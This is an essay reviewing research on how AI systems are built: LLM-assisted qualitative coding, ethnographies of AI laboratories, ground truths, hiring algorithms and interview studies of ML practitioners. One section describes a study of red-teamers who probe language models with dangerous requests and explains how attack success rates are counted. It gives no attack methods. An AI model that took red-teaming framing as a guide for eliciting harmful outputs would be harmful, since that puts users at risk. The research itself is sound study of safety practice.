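Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, tested how well OpenAI's GPT-4.1 could score interviews with mathematics teachers. Two experts had scored each of 72 transcripts from 0 to 2 on how well the teacher showed an understanding of each of four mathematical ideas, and settled their differences by discussion. The researchers developed their instructions on 12 transcripts and tested the model on the other 60. In the best version, the model received refined instructions with five examples, reasoned in four set steps, and scored each transcript ten times, with the majority deciding. It matched the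 experts on 81 per cent of the scores (kappa 0.61), but it matched all four of their scores in only 45 per cent of transcripts, and no version exceeded 47 per cent.

The details are less encouraging than the average. The refined instructions had passed a trial on five transcripts with a kappa above 0.61, but without the reasoning steps or repeated runs, kappa was only 0.49 on the 60 new ones. Five transcripts were evidently too few for a trial. Asking the model for step-by-step reasoning helped when the instructions were good but lowered kappa from 0.43 to 0.36 when they were not. On one of the mathematical ideas, the model agreed with the experts 93 per cent of the time but had a kappa of 0.20, the same pattern as with the interrupted objections. Repeated runs raised that kappa to 0.49, which reflects agreement on only two more transcripts out of 60.

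Results from 2025 vary just as much. *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on transcripts from physics education. After the prompts and settings were adjusted, the models reached a kappa above 0.6 on three themes and moderate agreement on a fourth. They were weaker on ideas that were not specific to physics. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (2025), ChatGPT's initial kappa was 0.46 on broad labels and 0.41 on finer ones. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, reached 0.75 and 0.63, but people must first label examples to train it, which makes it impractical for a study with thirty interviews.

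In all these tests, people had chosen the codes. Models have more trouble when they have to develop themes themselves. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026), a study of research on human-robot interaction, reports that in earlier comparisons models did better on descriptive themes than on interpretive ones, and tended to overgeneralise when they worked without preset themes. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) similarly reports that its model sorted codes into fewer and much larger themes than a human analyst did, although it attached more codes to each segment (2.33 against 1.85). At the start-up, a large theme called "concerns about data quality" could cover both the second-language essays and the handwritten ones, hiding the difference that forced the observer to change her claim.

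Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, tried to reproduce discussions between human coders. A model first picked out excerpts likely to match a code, so the coders never saw passages it had missed. Two AI coders then separately labelled excerpts from learning dialogues, human rights judgments, interview answers and medical abstracts, and debated the cases on which they differed. Results were more accurate with shorter codebooks. They were also more accurate when the coders debated intensely without reaching agreement, which suggests that a quick consensus between AI coders is a poor reason to trust their answer. The AI coders acknowledged each other's views and proposed alternatives much as people do, but fell short in asking questions to clear up uncertainty.

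The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-4.1 and the 2025 models and would probably score higher on the same tests. However, a researcher cannot assume that a high score on mathematics interviews carries over to conversations with engineers. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) criticizes the many studies that use whichever model is convenient and never test it on their own material. The interviewer could label 30 or 40 of her own passages, compare the model's codes with hers for each code separately, and then use the model to search the remaining transcripts for the codes on which it did well. She should still read the transcripts herself. A model cannot find the teacher's unfinished objection if the transcript does not show that she started one.

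### What a single team can show

However good the analysis, a year at a "typical" AI start-up does not reveal what AI start-ups typically do. Small (2009), in *How many cases do I need?*, argues that researchers go wrong when they try to make a single case representative. He imagines interviewing an American woman of average age, education and income about whether Turkey should join the European Union. Another 200 hours with her would not reveal what the average American thinks.

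One case can, however, show that something exists. The observer's notes show that a metric can disappear from a public report without anyone deciding to remove it for good, so a missing metric doesn't always mean that somebody chose to hide it. The notes don't show what share of companies this happens in. By Small's calculation, estimating such a share to within five percentage points would take a random sample of 385 from a large population.

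Small also distinguishes good from bad hypotheses. "AI start-ups drop metrics before demonstrations" is a bad hypothesis if the only evidence for it is that one start-up did so. A good hypothesis has the form "When X occurs, whether Y will follow depends on W", and comes from watching the process that connects them. The observer's revised claim has this form. It may still be wrong, but she has a reason to expect it to hold elsewhere, and another researcher would know what to look for.

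Interviewers can also work this way, treating each interview as a case that helps them choose the next, rather than treating the interviews together as a small sample. An interviewer might look for a second company whose customer had asked for an awkward number, expecting the company to have kept it. Small calls this literal replication. She might then try a university laboratory with no customers, where the theory predicts a different result, which he calls theoretical replication. She would refine her questions between interviews and stop when new ones added little. This approach does not let her estimate how common something is. If eleven of her sixteen companies dropped a metric, she cannot conclude that 69 per cent of all companies do.

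Pacewicz (2022), in *What Can You Do With a Single Case?*, calls the distinction between generalising about theory and generalising about facts "untenable". He argues that ethnographers who say they are building theory also make implicit claims about places they have not studied. This seems right, because readers would have little reason to read about the start-up's column if they thought it could happen only there, and a researcher who writes about "how AI teams lose metrics" implies that many do. Part of Small's argument still holds, since one case cannot show how common something is, but the observer ought to say openly where she expects her mechanism to operate.

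To do that, she has to decide what the start-up is a case of. *Which Cases Do I Need?* (2024) argues that researchers construct their cases by drawing the boundaries of a social category, which affects how widely their concepts apply. The observer could present the start-up as an AI team, as a small firm that depends on a few customers, or as a maker of school software. If the customer's expectations determined which numbers stayed, the closest comparison might be a small firm that sells accounting software and uses no AI.

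## What has long fieldwork shown about how teams build AI systems?

### What builders leave out of their own work

In the 1980s and 1990s, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe did fieldwork among the builders of expert systems, then a prominent kind of AI. An expert system holds a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and applies them to a case, such as a patient's symptoms. The people who wrote the rules called themselves knowledge engineers. *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a student paper by Roy on Forsythe's work, describes them as usually graduate students who sat down with an expert and slowly turned complicated reasoning into simple rules.

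Forsythe observed and interviewed knowledge engineers in several laboratories. After she died in 1997, colleagues collected her essays in *Studying Those Who Study Us*. Both her parents were computer scientists, so she was much more familiar with her subject than Latour had been with his at the Salk Institute.

Diana Forsythe found that knowledge engineers left out much of their work when they described it. They talked about solving problems and writing programs, but did not count the meetings, messages, teaching and machine maintenance that also took up their days.

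Forsythe connected this habit with a fault in expert systems, which could do well on their own subject and then fail absurdly just outside it. People in the field called this falling "off the knowledge cliff". A diagnostic program might, for example, suggest a pregnancy test for a man because no rule contained a fact that everybody in the clinic took for granted. The builders saw this as a purely technical problem. Forsythe argued that people who overlook the routine part of their own work will probably overlook it in an expert's work too, and so leave it out of the rules.

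Her argument is plausible but hard to test with her material. She would have needed to study a laboratory where engineers did pay attention to routine work and see whether its systems failed less often. The technical explanation could also be right, because everyday knowledge is very hard to write down as rules, even for an attentive engineer.

*Behind the Curtain* (Miller, 2026) describes a similar habit, based on a year inside a robotics laboratory. For months, the team's humanoid robot had failed to take the cap off a bottle. Late one night it succeeded, in a jittery motion, and everyone cheered. That success became one second of a demonstration video. The video did not show the failed attempts or the engineers who had guided the robot's movements by hand, arranged the room to suit its limits or done the work for it.

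They would not see the repairs either. In Miller's second week, a senior roboticist mentioned at lunch that the robot was broken and that fixing it would take ten hours or more. He could estimate the time because the team had done it many times. Even experienced repairers often made a mistake halfway through and had to take everything apart again, and repairs commonly took several days to two weeks.

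Miller noticed that the engineers themselves thought little of the missing labour, which might otherwise be put down to marketing. One of them called it "just tinkering" and said it was not impressive at all. Outsiders rarely heard about the failures because the team didn't think they were worth mentioning. An interviewer who asked how the robot was coming along would probably have heard about the bottle but not about the two weeks the robot spent in pieces.

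Miller goes further and concludes that the machine autonomy in the headlines "is not a real feature" but a performance. This seems right for a conference demonstration in which a hidden operator controlled every movement of a robot as it hugged a speaker. It is less clear for the bottle video, because months of help before an attempt do not show that the robot had help during it. The video's more serious omission is the success rate, since a robot that opens one bottle in 200 could produce the same second of successful footage as one that opens 190. Miller's source for the episode is also a 2024 article, so it is weak evidence of what robots could do by late 2026.

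### What experts say and what they know

Forsythe's other main finding was that knowledge engineers treated what a specialist told them in interviews as that person's knowledge. According to Roy's summary, she contrasted their view of knowledge with that of social scientists. The engineers thought knowledge was in one person's head, could be stated by that person, and held true everywhere. Social scientists think that much knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but can't put it into words, and that some of it lies in how an organisation works. They therefore observe people as well as interviewing them, and compare the results. Most expert systems also relied on a single expert, whom the builders took to represent the entire field.

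Suppose a doctor says that she orders a scan when a headache has lasted three days, and a knowledge engineer writes this down as a rule. Someone who watched her for a week might find that she also orders a scan on the first day if the nurse who admitted the patient looks worried. The doctor was truthful as far as she knew, since she may never have noticed that she does this. But the program will have no rule for it and no information about whether the nurse looked worried.

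Fleck, in *Knowing Engineers?*, challenged Forsythe's account of the engineers. Forsythe replied in *STS (Re)constructs Anthropology*. As its title suggests, she saw the dispute as partly about how scholars in science and technology studies (STS) understood anthropology. AcaWiki's *Studying Those Who Study Us*, a reader's summary of her book, describes the exchange as illuminating because Forsythe comes across in it as "unabashedly critical".

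Her critical stance makes it harder to say what she found, because she judged the engineers by a theory of knowledge they did not share. When an engineer says "knowledge", he may mean only what he can put into a rule, which could be a sensible definition for someone who has to deliver a working program. Calling that definition too narrow does not by itself show that he is mistaken. The criticism is stronger when the narrow definition has consequences, as it did here. According to Roy, users resisted many expert systems that performed very well in technical tests.

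Roy objects that Forsythe looked at too small a part of AI. Other researchers in the field were already writing that any representation of knowledge is an incomplete substitute for the real thing. Knowledge engineers may have had a narrow idea of knowledge because their tools accepted only rules. This explains the engineers' view better than Forsythe does, but it doesn't answer her criticism of their systems. Roy agrees with her that the interviews lost part of what experts knew and distorted some of the rest.

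Van den Broek (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence at Work*, studied an attempt in recruitment to have machine learning find patterns in records of past cases, so that developers would not have to ask experts. She did three years of fieldwork at a company that sold hiring software and at its main client. A separate account that she published with two colleagues in 2021 covers two years and concentrates on the developers. The developers tried to exclude domain experts because they wanted results that did not depend on experts' opinions, but the system also had to be relevant to the people who did the hiring.

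Over those two years, the developers went back and forth between excluding the experts' knowledge and letting it back in, and ended with a hybrid practice that relied on both machine learning and expertise. Developers and experts had learned from each other, partly because working closely with the system made them think about how they reached their own conclusions. A researcher who had visited only at the beginning could have reported that machine learning was pushing experts out, while one who had visited only at the end could have reported that the two groups worked together, without knowing that the developers had planned to work without the experts. Determining whether the hybrid practice picked better employees would require records of how the new staff turned out.

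### An algorithm that needed a ground truth

Jaton spent two and a half years in a Swiss laboratory small enough for him to follow individual projects closely. His first case study is about three young computer scientists, whom he calls the Group, who were trying to publish an algorithm for saliency detection, in which a program finds the parts of a photograph that attract people's attention. He joined them in the middle of a working session in the laboratory's cafeteria.

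Saliency researchers already had ground truths, but these mostly contained pictures with one obvious object and marked each part as belonging to the object or not. The Group was interested in busier photographs, where several things attract attention, some more than others. Nobody could train or test an algorithm for this while the accepted answers allowed for only one object, so the three had to build a new ground truth. They gathered photographs, paid people online to mark what caught their eye, and turned the marks into target images for the algorithm to reproduce.

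In Jaton's account, the group he studied had to do a lot of work before it had a problem that an algorithm could solve, whereas textbooks usually start with a problem and ask for the algorithm that solves it best. He concludes that "to a certain extent, we get the algorithms of our ground truths".

A simpler task shows what he means. Jaton (2023), in *Groundwork for AI*, describes a public set of 32,203 images for training and testing programs that detect faces. Annotators put a rectangle around each face, and the set records each rectangle as four numbers: two for its position in the image, one for its width and one for its height. Researchers then compare detectors by precision and recall:

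precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all faces that the annotators marked

Given a photograph of eight people in front of a poster that shows two more faces, one detector might find only the eight people, while another also finds the two faces on the poster. Which detector counts as better depends on whether the annotators labeled the faces on the poster.

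| | Annotators marked 8 faces | Annotators marked all 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | Precision 100%, recall 100% | Precision 100%, recall 80% |
| Detector B | Precision 80%, recall 100% | Precision 100%, recall 100% |

The two detectors swap rank between the first column and the second, though neither has changed. The annotators' choice also affects training, since a detector trained on the set with eight faces learns to ignore posters.

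The words "to a certain extent" are necessary because a ground truth determines what counts as success, but not how to achieve it. Several teams published detectors for the same set of faces, and researchers plot them against one another because some work much better than others. Besides building ground truths, Jaton describes two other activities, programming and "formulating", which means expressing relationships in the data as mathematics. The three activities constantly influenced each other.

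He was also surprised by how rarely he had to refer to his colleagues' thoughts to explain this work. They wrote on scrap paper, compared graphs, inspected databases and took coffee breaks, and a series of these small actions sometimes produced a database or a program. To show this, he had to describe the actions in great detail. Even a minor one can take a dozen pages, which he admits limits how many cases he can present, and he presents only three from more than two years of fieldwork.

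People may dispute a ground truth and use it anyway. Jaton later interviewed 12 specialists in biological data who had worked on a reference set for cancer research between 2016 and 2020. The set was for algorithms that predict which protein fragments on a patient's tumour will provoke an immune response. These fragments are hard to observe directly, and both the biology and the ways of measuring the response changed somewhat during the project, so the accepted answers remained open to challenge. Researchers still adopted the set, at least for the time being, because it had taken enormous effort and they needed something to test their algorithms against. Jaton relied on interviews and publications and did not watch the disagreements as they happened.

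*Pixels and Weights* (Engdahl, 2025), a dissertation based on fieldwork and interviews in several computer vision laboratories, shows how a large group builds a ground truth. One study follows the making of a benchmark from recordings of daily activities. The builders needed standards for what counts as a daily activity, how to turn it into data, how to label the data and how to score the models. Besides writing these standards down, they had to do what Engdahl calls alignment work, the less visible effort of reaching agreements and keeping everyone to them. For instance, if one site films the cooking and another also films the washing-up, somebody has to notice and get them to agree.

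Engdahl questions researchers' common claim that such recordings show life "in the wild", because the researchers' efforts to keep the recordings consistent extended to the filming itself. People who know what a project needs may do their chores a little differently. A model could then score well on the benchmark but do worse in the kitchens of people who don't know about the project. He cannot say how much worse, because that would require testing the models in such kitchens.

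Engdahl also describes daily work that looks different from the Group's. Much of it was "pipeline welding", in which researchers join existing components into a model that runs. They could not fully see how the finished models worked, but they made sense of them together by swapping what he calls tricks and hacks. In other projects, scientists took a model that someone else had trained and adapted it to local needs. The model depended on a ground truth that these scientists had not built, and they may never have looked at the marks in it.

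### Does the claim hold for language models?

Developers of today's AI products often start with a model someone else has trained, usually a large language model. Jaton left his laboratory in 2016, before such models existed in their present form, so his fieldwork cannot show whether his claim applies to them. The claim fits some stages of their training better than others.

In the first stage, a model learns to predict each piece of text from the pieces before it. For each piece, software calculates a penalty,

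−log p(the piece that came next, given all the pieces before it)

where p is the probability that the model had assigned to that piece. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if the model gave the right piece a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it only 0.01. Training reduces the average penalty over a huge amount of text.

The texts used to train a language model supply their own accepted answers, so nobody has to label them. Jaton's claim holds here in a weaker form. Developers choose which texts to include and in what proportions, and a model trained on very little Swahili will be poor at it. But language models can also do many things for which nobody built a ground truth, such as explaining jokes, whereas the Group's algorithm could only find salient parts of photographs.

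The later stages look more like Jaton's laboratory. Developers pay people to write good answers or to pick the better of two, or, like the university chatbot team, they have a second model score answers against a list of criteria. These judgements define what a good answer is. If raters tend to prefer long answers, the model will learn to give long answers, and it will seem to have improved when similar raters test it.

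The claim is weakest for tasks whose results can be checked automatically. Software can run a model's program against tests, and a proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof it writes. People still choose the tests and the theorems, but they don't need to know the answer in advance, so the model can go beyond what they know. A detector that learns to reproduce annotators' rectangles might also outdo the annotators, but its score would not show this.

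Benchmarks with a fixed answer key have the same weakness. Once a model outperforms the people who wrote the key, it loses marks for correct answers wherever the key is wrong. Jaton's phrase works better as a description of how developers judge language models than as an explanation of what the models can do.

### How a business aim becomes a prediction target

Before anyone can build a ground truth, somebody has to decide what the system should predict. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), by Samir Passi and Solon Barocas, describes how a corporate team made this decision. It draws on six months of fieldwork, during which Passi worked as a data scientist at the company.

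One of the company's businesses collected enquiries from people with poor credit who wanted to buy a car, and sold the enquiries to dealers. Managers wanted higher-quality enquiries, and the data scientists had to turn "quality" into something a model could predict. The most natural target was whether a dealer would finance the purchase, but the company had too little data on dealers' decisions. The team instead tried to predict whether a person's credit score was above or below a cut-off.

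The same person can rank differently under the two targets. A dealer who looks at the whole application might finance someone with a low score and a steady job, but a model that predicts scores will rank that person at the bottom. An auditor who examined only the finished model could miss this, because the model might predict scores equally well for everyone. Passi and Barocas found that people negotiated the target as they went along and rarely discussed its fairness explicitly. Passi heard these negotiations because he was a colleague, which also means he may have influenced them.

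At another company, fairness was the stated aim from the start. In *Hiring Algorithms*, Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019) studied a multinational they call MultiCo, which had just begun to use AI to recruit graduate trainees. From October 2018 to April 2019, they spent 726 hours as non-participant observers, attending 110 meetings and 27 selection events, and held 32 formal and 18 informal interviews.

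Every year more than 10,000 people applied for 100 trainee positions at MultiCo. The HR team thought managers' personal bias was making the selection unfair. An outside supplier offered computer games that measured skills and traits such as assertiveness. In a pilot, 40 of MultiCo's top performers completed the supplier's tests, and MultiCo's AI team used the results to build an algorithm. The algorithm gave each candidate a percentage for how closely their traits matched those of the top performers.

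In effect, MultiCo had defined "fair" as "similar to 40 of our employees". The company had identified those employees by their appraisal scores, so its ground truth depended on earlier judgements of staff, presumably including some by managers whose bias it wanted to remove. The ground truth also included nobody the company had wrongly rejected. Forty employees was also a small sample for four trainee programmes in ten locations, an average of ten per programme.

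In the pilot, assessors seemed to favour extraverted candidates, while the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee. HR managers took this as a sign of bias and mentioned it at every final selection panel. They may have been right, but there were so few top performers that the difference could be partly due to chance.

Once people used the system every day, it became clear that they meant different things by fairness. The HR team had agreed on one cut-off score for everybody to keep the process consistent, but some programmes attracted few applicants and still had places to fill. Recruiters could insist on at least 85 per cent for a popular programme in Germany, but for a programme in Britain, one recruiter said, "we cannot be so picky". Recruiters also made exceptions for candidates who had just missed the cut-off. This worried the HR manager, who wanted a "super fair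 process" with no changes during the year.

Managers cared more about whether the result was right. A sales manager was furious that he could not hire his own intern, who had done well in the job but failed the AI assessment. The intern, whose score of 30 per cent supposedly showed an inability to concentrate, was calmer and said this was "kind of true". Other managers feared that the company was "cloning people" and began to assess candidates on qualities that the assessment's games did not measure.

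Some candidates felt that a game gave them no chance to show what they could do. One applicant with a low score opened a second account under another e-mail address and did much better. HR rejected him anyway, because other candidates had only one attempt.

The people who ran the data project were unhappy too. They discovered that recruiters had let one group of candidates through without applying the algorithm, and that one recruiter had used the wrong algorithm for a week. The manager in charge called the assessment unfair, though the lapse also spoiled her comparison of selection with and without AI. The lapse did produce one informative result, a job offer to a candidate in Spain whom the algorithm would have rejected. Human assessors had also turned down candidates with scores of 92 per cent. At a meeting in spring 2019, the HR manager asked whether the AI assessment actually worked,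 and the data manager asked the same about the human assessment.

Nobody in the room could settle this with the data they had, because the algorithm and the assessors could agree and both be wrong. To find out, MultiCo would have had to hire some candidates regardless of their scores and see how they were doing a year or two later.

Van den Broek and colleagues conclude that AI shaped what people at MultiCo came to regard as ethical, without making the company more or less ethical. They present their findings as preliminary. Their evidence for the clashes is strong because they were there when people argued. Their claim that everyone shared one idea of fairness before the system arrived is weaker. MultiCo was already using the system when they began to observe, so they had to infer the earlier period from other evidence. Managers and recruiters may have disagreed about fairness for years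 before they had a percentage to argue about.

### Comparing the studies

| Study | Site | Time | Researcher's role | What the fieldwork revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forsythe | Laboratories building expert systems | Extended fieldwork from the 1980s | Observer and interviewer | Work and knowledge that engineers left out |
| Jaton | Image-processing laboratory | About two and a half years | Full member | Researchers building a new ground truth before they had a problem to solve |
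| Passi and Barocas | Corporate data science team | Six months | Passi worked as a data scientist | A business aim changing to fit the data |
| Van den Broek and colleagues | Company using AI to hire | Seven months | Non-participant observers | Groups disagreeing about fairness |
| The 2021 hiring study | Developers of a hiring system | Two years | Ethnographers | Experts returning to a process that was supposed to exclude them |
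| Engdahl | Several computer vision laboratories | Fieldwork at several sites | Observer and interviewer | Agreements behind a benchmark |
| Miller | Robotics laboratory | One year | Embedded researcher | Labour missing from a demonstration |

In most of these studies, people replaced something they wanted with something they could get. Knowledge engineers wanted expertise and got an expert's answers. MultiCo wanted good future employees and used the traits of 40 current ones. They usually had a practical reason and were not being careless or dishonest. But someone who saw only the finished system would often not know that anything had been replaced.

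The agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it looks. Several of the researchers work in a tradition of looking for hidden labour and for the choices behind apparently neutral facts, and some of them know each other's work well; Engdahl, for example, thanks Jaton in his acknowledgements. None of the researchers set out to find a team whose prediction target was close to its real aim, though such teams probably exist. A fieldworker could look for one, perhaps in a company that forecasts electricity demand, where the meter records what people want to know.

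The researchers' roles affected what they could see. At MultiCo, the observers belonged to none of the groups and could hear recruiters, managers, candidates and data specialists complain about one another. Someone employed on the data team would have known more about the algorithm but might have heard much less from the sales manager. Passi and Jaton took part in technical work and could follow decisions that the people making them hardly noticed. None of these studies had both kinds of researcher at one site, which would have been useful.

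The timing of the fieldwork seems to have mattered as much as its length. Seven months at MultiCo covered the period when the disagreements came out, while a year that ended with the launch would have missed them. Miller saw a repair in the second week but needed longer to learn that repairs were routine. The two years with the developers of the hiring system were valuable mainly because the developers changed their minds during that time.

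Even a much longer stay would not show how much the replacements mattered. Passi could see that the team used credit scores because it didn't have the dealers' decisions. He would have needed those decisions to measure how many people the replacement would have harmed.

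## What have interviews across many teams shown?

Passi watched one team settle for predicting credit scores because it lacked data on dealers' decisions. His fieldwork could not show whether other companies make similar compromises, and repeating it would take about six months at each one. Interviews at many companies can show much sooner whether a problem recurs and how it varies.

A fieldworker who studies one organisation can easily mistake its way of working for the usual one. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 45 people at 28 organisations that were putting machine learning into products. Thirteen of the organisations started with the model and designed a product around it, another 13 started with the product and made the model fit it, and two followed no clear order. Where the model came first and separate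 teams built the model and the product, the product team typically joined late and had little bargaining power.

Interviews also give some access to closed settings. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed red teamers, who probe language models for harmful behaviour. They chose interviews partly because companies keep this work confidential, as academic teams usually do until they publish. They also argue that observation is poor at bringing out people's reasons. This seems overstated, since most observers ask questions too.

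### Fairness and neglected data in earlier studies

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 large companies for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*. To recruit them, the researchers wrote to people on teams whose products had been reported in the news as biased, e-mailed their own contacts, and asked everyone to pass the invitation on. Many people declined, often because they feared that the press would identify their employer. The researchers then surveyed 267 practitioners to see how common the problems raised in the interviews were.

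At the time, academic work on fairness mostly took the training data as fixed and tried to correct the model. Most interviewees said their teams would change the data first. In the survey, 73 per cent of respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem said they had collected more training data, although only about 56 people were in that group.

Two interviewees described problems much like the one at the invented start-up. An engineer working on automated essay scoring needed high-scoring essays by African American students, which were rare in the data, and wanted to find them without paying people to score every essay. A technical director thought the important group for such systems might be non-native speakers, whom a team could miss if it considered only ethnicity and gender. Knowing which group to check was not always enough to fix the problem. Customers of an image-captioning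 team complained that the system misidentified celebrities from some countries, but the team could not simply add the right pictures because nobody on it knew what the Taiwanese celebrities looked like.

Holstein and colleagues warn that their interviewees may have been unusually motivated, because the researchers sought out teams that had received bad publicity. The interviews therefore can't show how much a typical team cares about fairness. In the survey, 36 per cent said that their team did not prioritise fairness at all, but the survey spread through contacts and social media, so its respondents may not have been typical either.

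Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa, who worked on problems such as cancer detection and landslides. They recruited the participants through developer communities, mailing lists, their own contacts and referrals. They mainly found that data work earned less credit than model work, and that neglecting it caused problems much later. For example, developers had trained eye-disease detection models on clean images, and the models failed in use when the images had specks of dust on them.

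The researchers call such delayed and compounding problems "data cascades", and report that 49 of 53 participants (92 per cent) had experienced at least one. All the participants worked in high-stakes fields, and the researchers had asked them specifically about the later effects of data quality, so the figure does not show what share of AI projects have this problem.

Later studies have found both problems again, in somewhat different forms. Hopkins and Booth (2021) report in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* that teams outside the largest technology companies also turned to more diverse data when they worried about bias. The low status of data work reappears among the red-teamers. One, with a machine learning background, did not much like rewriting prompts because he felt it contributed little technically. Although few people did this job in 2020, he ranked it much as earlier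 practitioners had ranked data cleaning.

### Collaboration, and companies with less money

Nahar and colleagues recruited their 45 participants through personal networks, industry events, LinkedIn and recommendations. Most worked outside the largest technology companies. Data scientists and software engineers had most trouble working together at three points: agreeing on what the product and the model must do, negotiating the amount and quality of training data, and fitting the model into the rest of the software. At one organisation, the only data scientist on an eight-person team felt rather isolated. At another, the model's builders worked for a different company, and the two teams dealt with each other formally and at a distance.

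The sample included few managers and no clients. In several organisations the researchers could interview only one person, so they heard one side of any conflict. Developers on government projects refused interviews more often than others. The BARD study suggests that the difficulty over requirements has persisted. Its teams learned what an AI agent had to do by building it and watching it fail.

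Hopkins and Booth objected that most earlier studies drew on large technology companies and universities because researchers could reach them easily. They interviewed 17 people elsewhere, 12 of them at start-ups, whom they found through cold e-mails, their own contacts and referrals. Many of the problems were familiar, but lack of money made them worse. Large companies may train a model several times on the same data and keep the best version. A start-up that analysed videos of dogs could not afford this, and its model sometimes became worse for no clear reason after retraining. Users of two small language-learning products expected them to translate as well as Google did.

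Several companies turned the researchers down, saying they "don't do ML", even when their marketing advertised it. Most of the people who agreed to take part were executives, directors or investors, and only two had the title of data engineer or data scientist. The study is therefore better evidence of what worries people who run small companies than of how their engineers work. Nahar and colleagues later also found that smaller organisations and newcomers to machine learning struggled more.

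### How red-teamers decide that a model has failed

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues searched public platforms for red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations designed to make a model misbehave. They ranked the people behind them by downloads, citations and similar measures, and invited 76, of whom 22 agreed. Twelve had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones.

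Twenty of the participants saw red teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts for those that break the model. They usually judged a method by its attack success rate:

attack success rate = attacks that succeed / attacks attempted

The other two saw it as detecting content such as hate speech or self-contradiction, and compared the results with labels fixed in advance.

The formula does not define a successful attack. A model may refuse a request and then answer it in the same reply, or give instructions for a bomb that would not work. In a hypothetical test, a red-teamer sends 200 dangerous requests. The model goes along with 60 of them, but only 15 of its answers contain anything usable. The attack success rate is 30 per cent if every request the model goes along with counts as a success, and 7.5 per cent if only usable answers count.

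Participants had trouble with less dramatic cases too. Two were unsure whether a model's output infringes copyright if it contains the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song. Another, who was working abroad, could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the one he was in.

Many participants adopted someone else's definition of harm. People who reused a dataset usually kept its categories of harm, though one deleted 100 prompts about copyright because he disagreed with their labels. Others used a second language model to judge the answers, since some projects produced too many for people to read. One participant used three automated evaluators with different criteria, but found that a model could score the same prompt differently on different occasions. Eight participants had people check at least some of the results, mostly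 without a set rule for choosing which ones. Jaton's point about ground truths applies here, because the researcher who first labelled a popular dataset may decide what dozens of later studies count as harm.

The researchers conclude that red-teamers neglect the context in which people use a model, the particular people at risk, and harm that develops over a long conversation. Nineteen of the 22 tested only single exchanges. The conclusion fits these participants, but the study can't show how frontier companies test their models, because 15 of the participants were doctoral students and only three of the 16 invited industry practitioners agreed to take part. Sampling from published datasets may also have favoured single prompts, which are easier to share and reuse.

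### Developers who build on other people's models

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied developers who build on models that others have trained. They contacted 667 users of Hugging Face, the largest public registry of such models, and interviewed 13 of them. They also interviewed five people from their own network, and analysed 16 of the 18 interviews. In addition, they surveyed 86 practitioners through a paid research platform and examined 874 reported AI incidents.

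The developers knew about risks such as leaked data, biased output and invented facts, but did little about them early on, when preparing a project and choosing a model. They mentioned a lack of concrete guidance and poor documentation. This resembles the trouble that Nahar and colleagues found between data scientists and engineers, except that the two sides now often work for different organisations, so engineers can't easily ask what data a model was trained on.

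It also limits the remedy that Holstein's interviewees preferred, because someone who adapts a model can add their own data but can't change the data its makers used.

About 2 per cent of the Hugging Face users Gao and colleagues contacted gave an interview, and those who did may have been more interested in AI failures than the rest. When asked about "AI safety", participants mostly talked about practical failures. The researchers present this as the developers' own understanding of the term, and early answers support that interpretation. But when participants brought up carbon emissions or superintelligence, the interviewers steered them back to technical failures. The study therefore shows little about how much these developers worry about larger dangers.

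### Social-good projects and diverse teams

Dennison and colleagues found that human labour mattered more than technical expertise alone in the eight projects they studied. Developers and domain experts had to work together on local vocabulary, checking answers and deciding what counted as correct in farming or medicine. Institutional support also determined whether a system got beyond a pilot. The researchers recruited their 17 participants by cold e-mail and through their own networks.

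The researchers selected only projects that already had active users, ranging from fewer than 500 people to about 350,000. Without failed projects for comparison, it is hard to say that human labour caused the success, because projects that never reached users may have involved just as much of it. The researchers also interviewed the people who built and ran the systems but not the farmers, patients and teachers who used them.

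de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, drew on 25 professionals from four projects at one software company in Brazil and Portugal. They started with people who were available and then used referrals and targeted invitations. Participants described six ways in which diverse teams help to deal with bias, including noticing it earlier and having more empathy for users. In the most concrete example, the presence of a deaf colleague led a team to rethink how people would interact with its system.

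These accounts are evidence that such things happen, but not that diverse teams build fairer systems. The researchers asked what role diversity plays in reducing bias, which seems to assume that it plays one, and they did not compare these teams with less diverse ones. Nobody measured the bias of the four systems. The paper's figures for interview length also appear inconsistent. At least 22 people gave live interviews of 23 minutes or more, which would total over eight hours, but the paper reports less than five hours of recordings.

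Holstein and colleagues were more cautious about diversity. They thought recruiting more diverse teams might help but would not be enough for products used around the world, because no single team can know every culture. The two findings are compatible, because a deaf colleague can improve a sign-language system and still lack knowledge that other products need, such as what Taiwanese celebrities look like.

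### What frontier-company researchers say

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report their August and September 2025 interviews with frontier-company researchers in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, of whom seven worked at frontier companies and four used to. They found seven participants through papers on subjects such as self-improving AI, eight through workshops, and ten through contacts and referrals.

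Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This proportion can't be generalised to all AI researchers, because the recruitment favoured people who had already thought about the subject. The paper makes no claim about a consensus.

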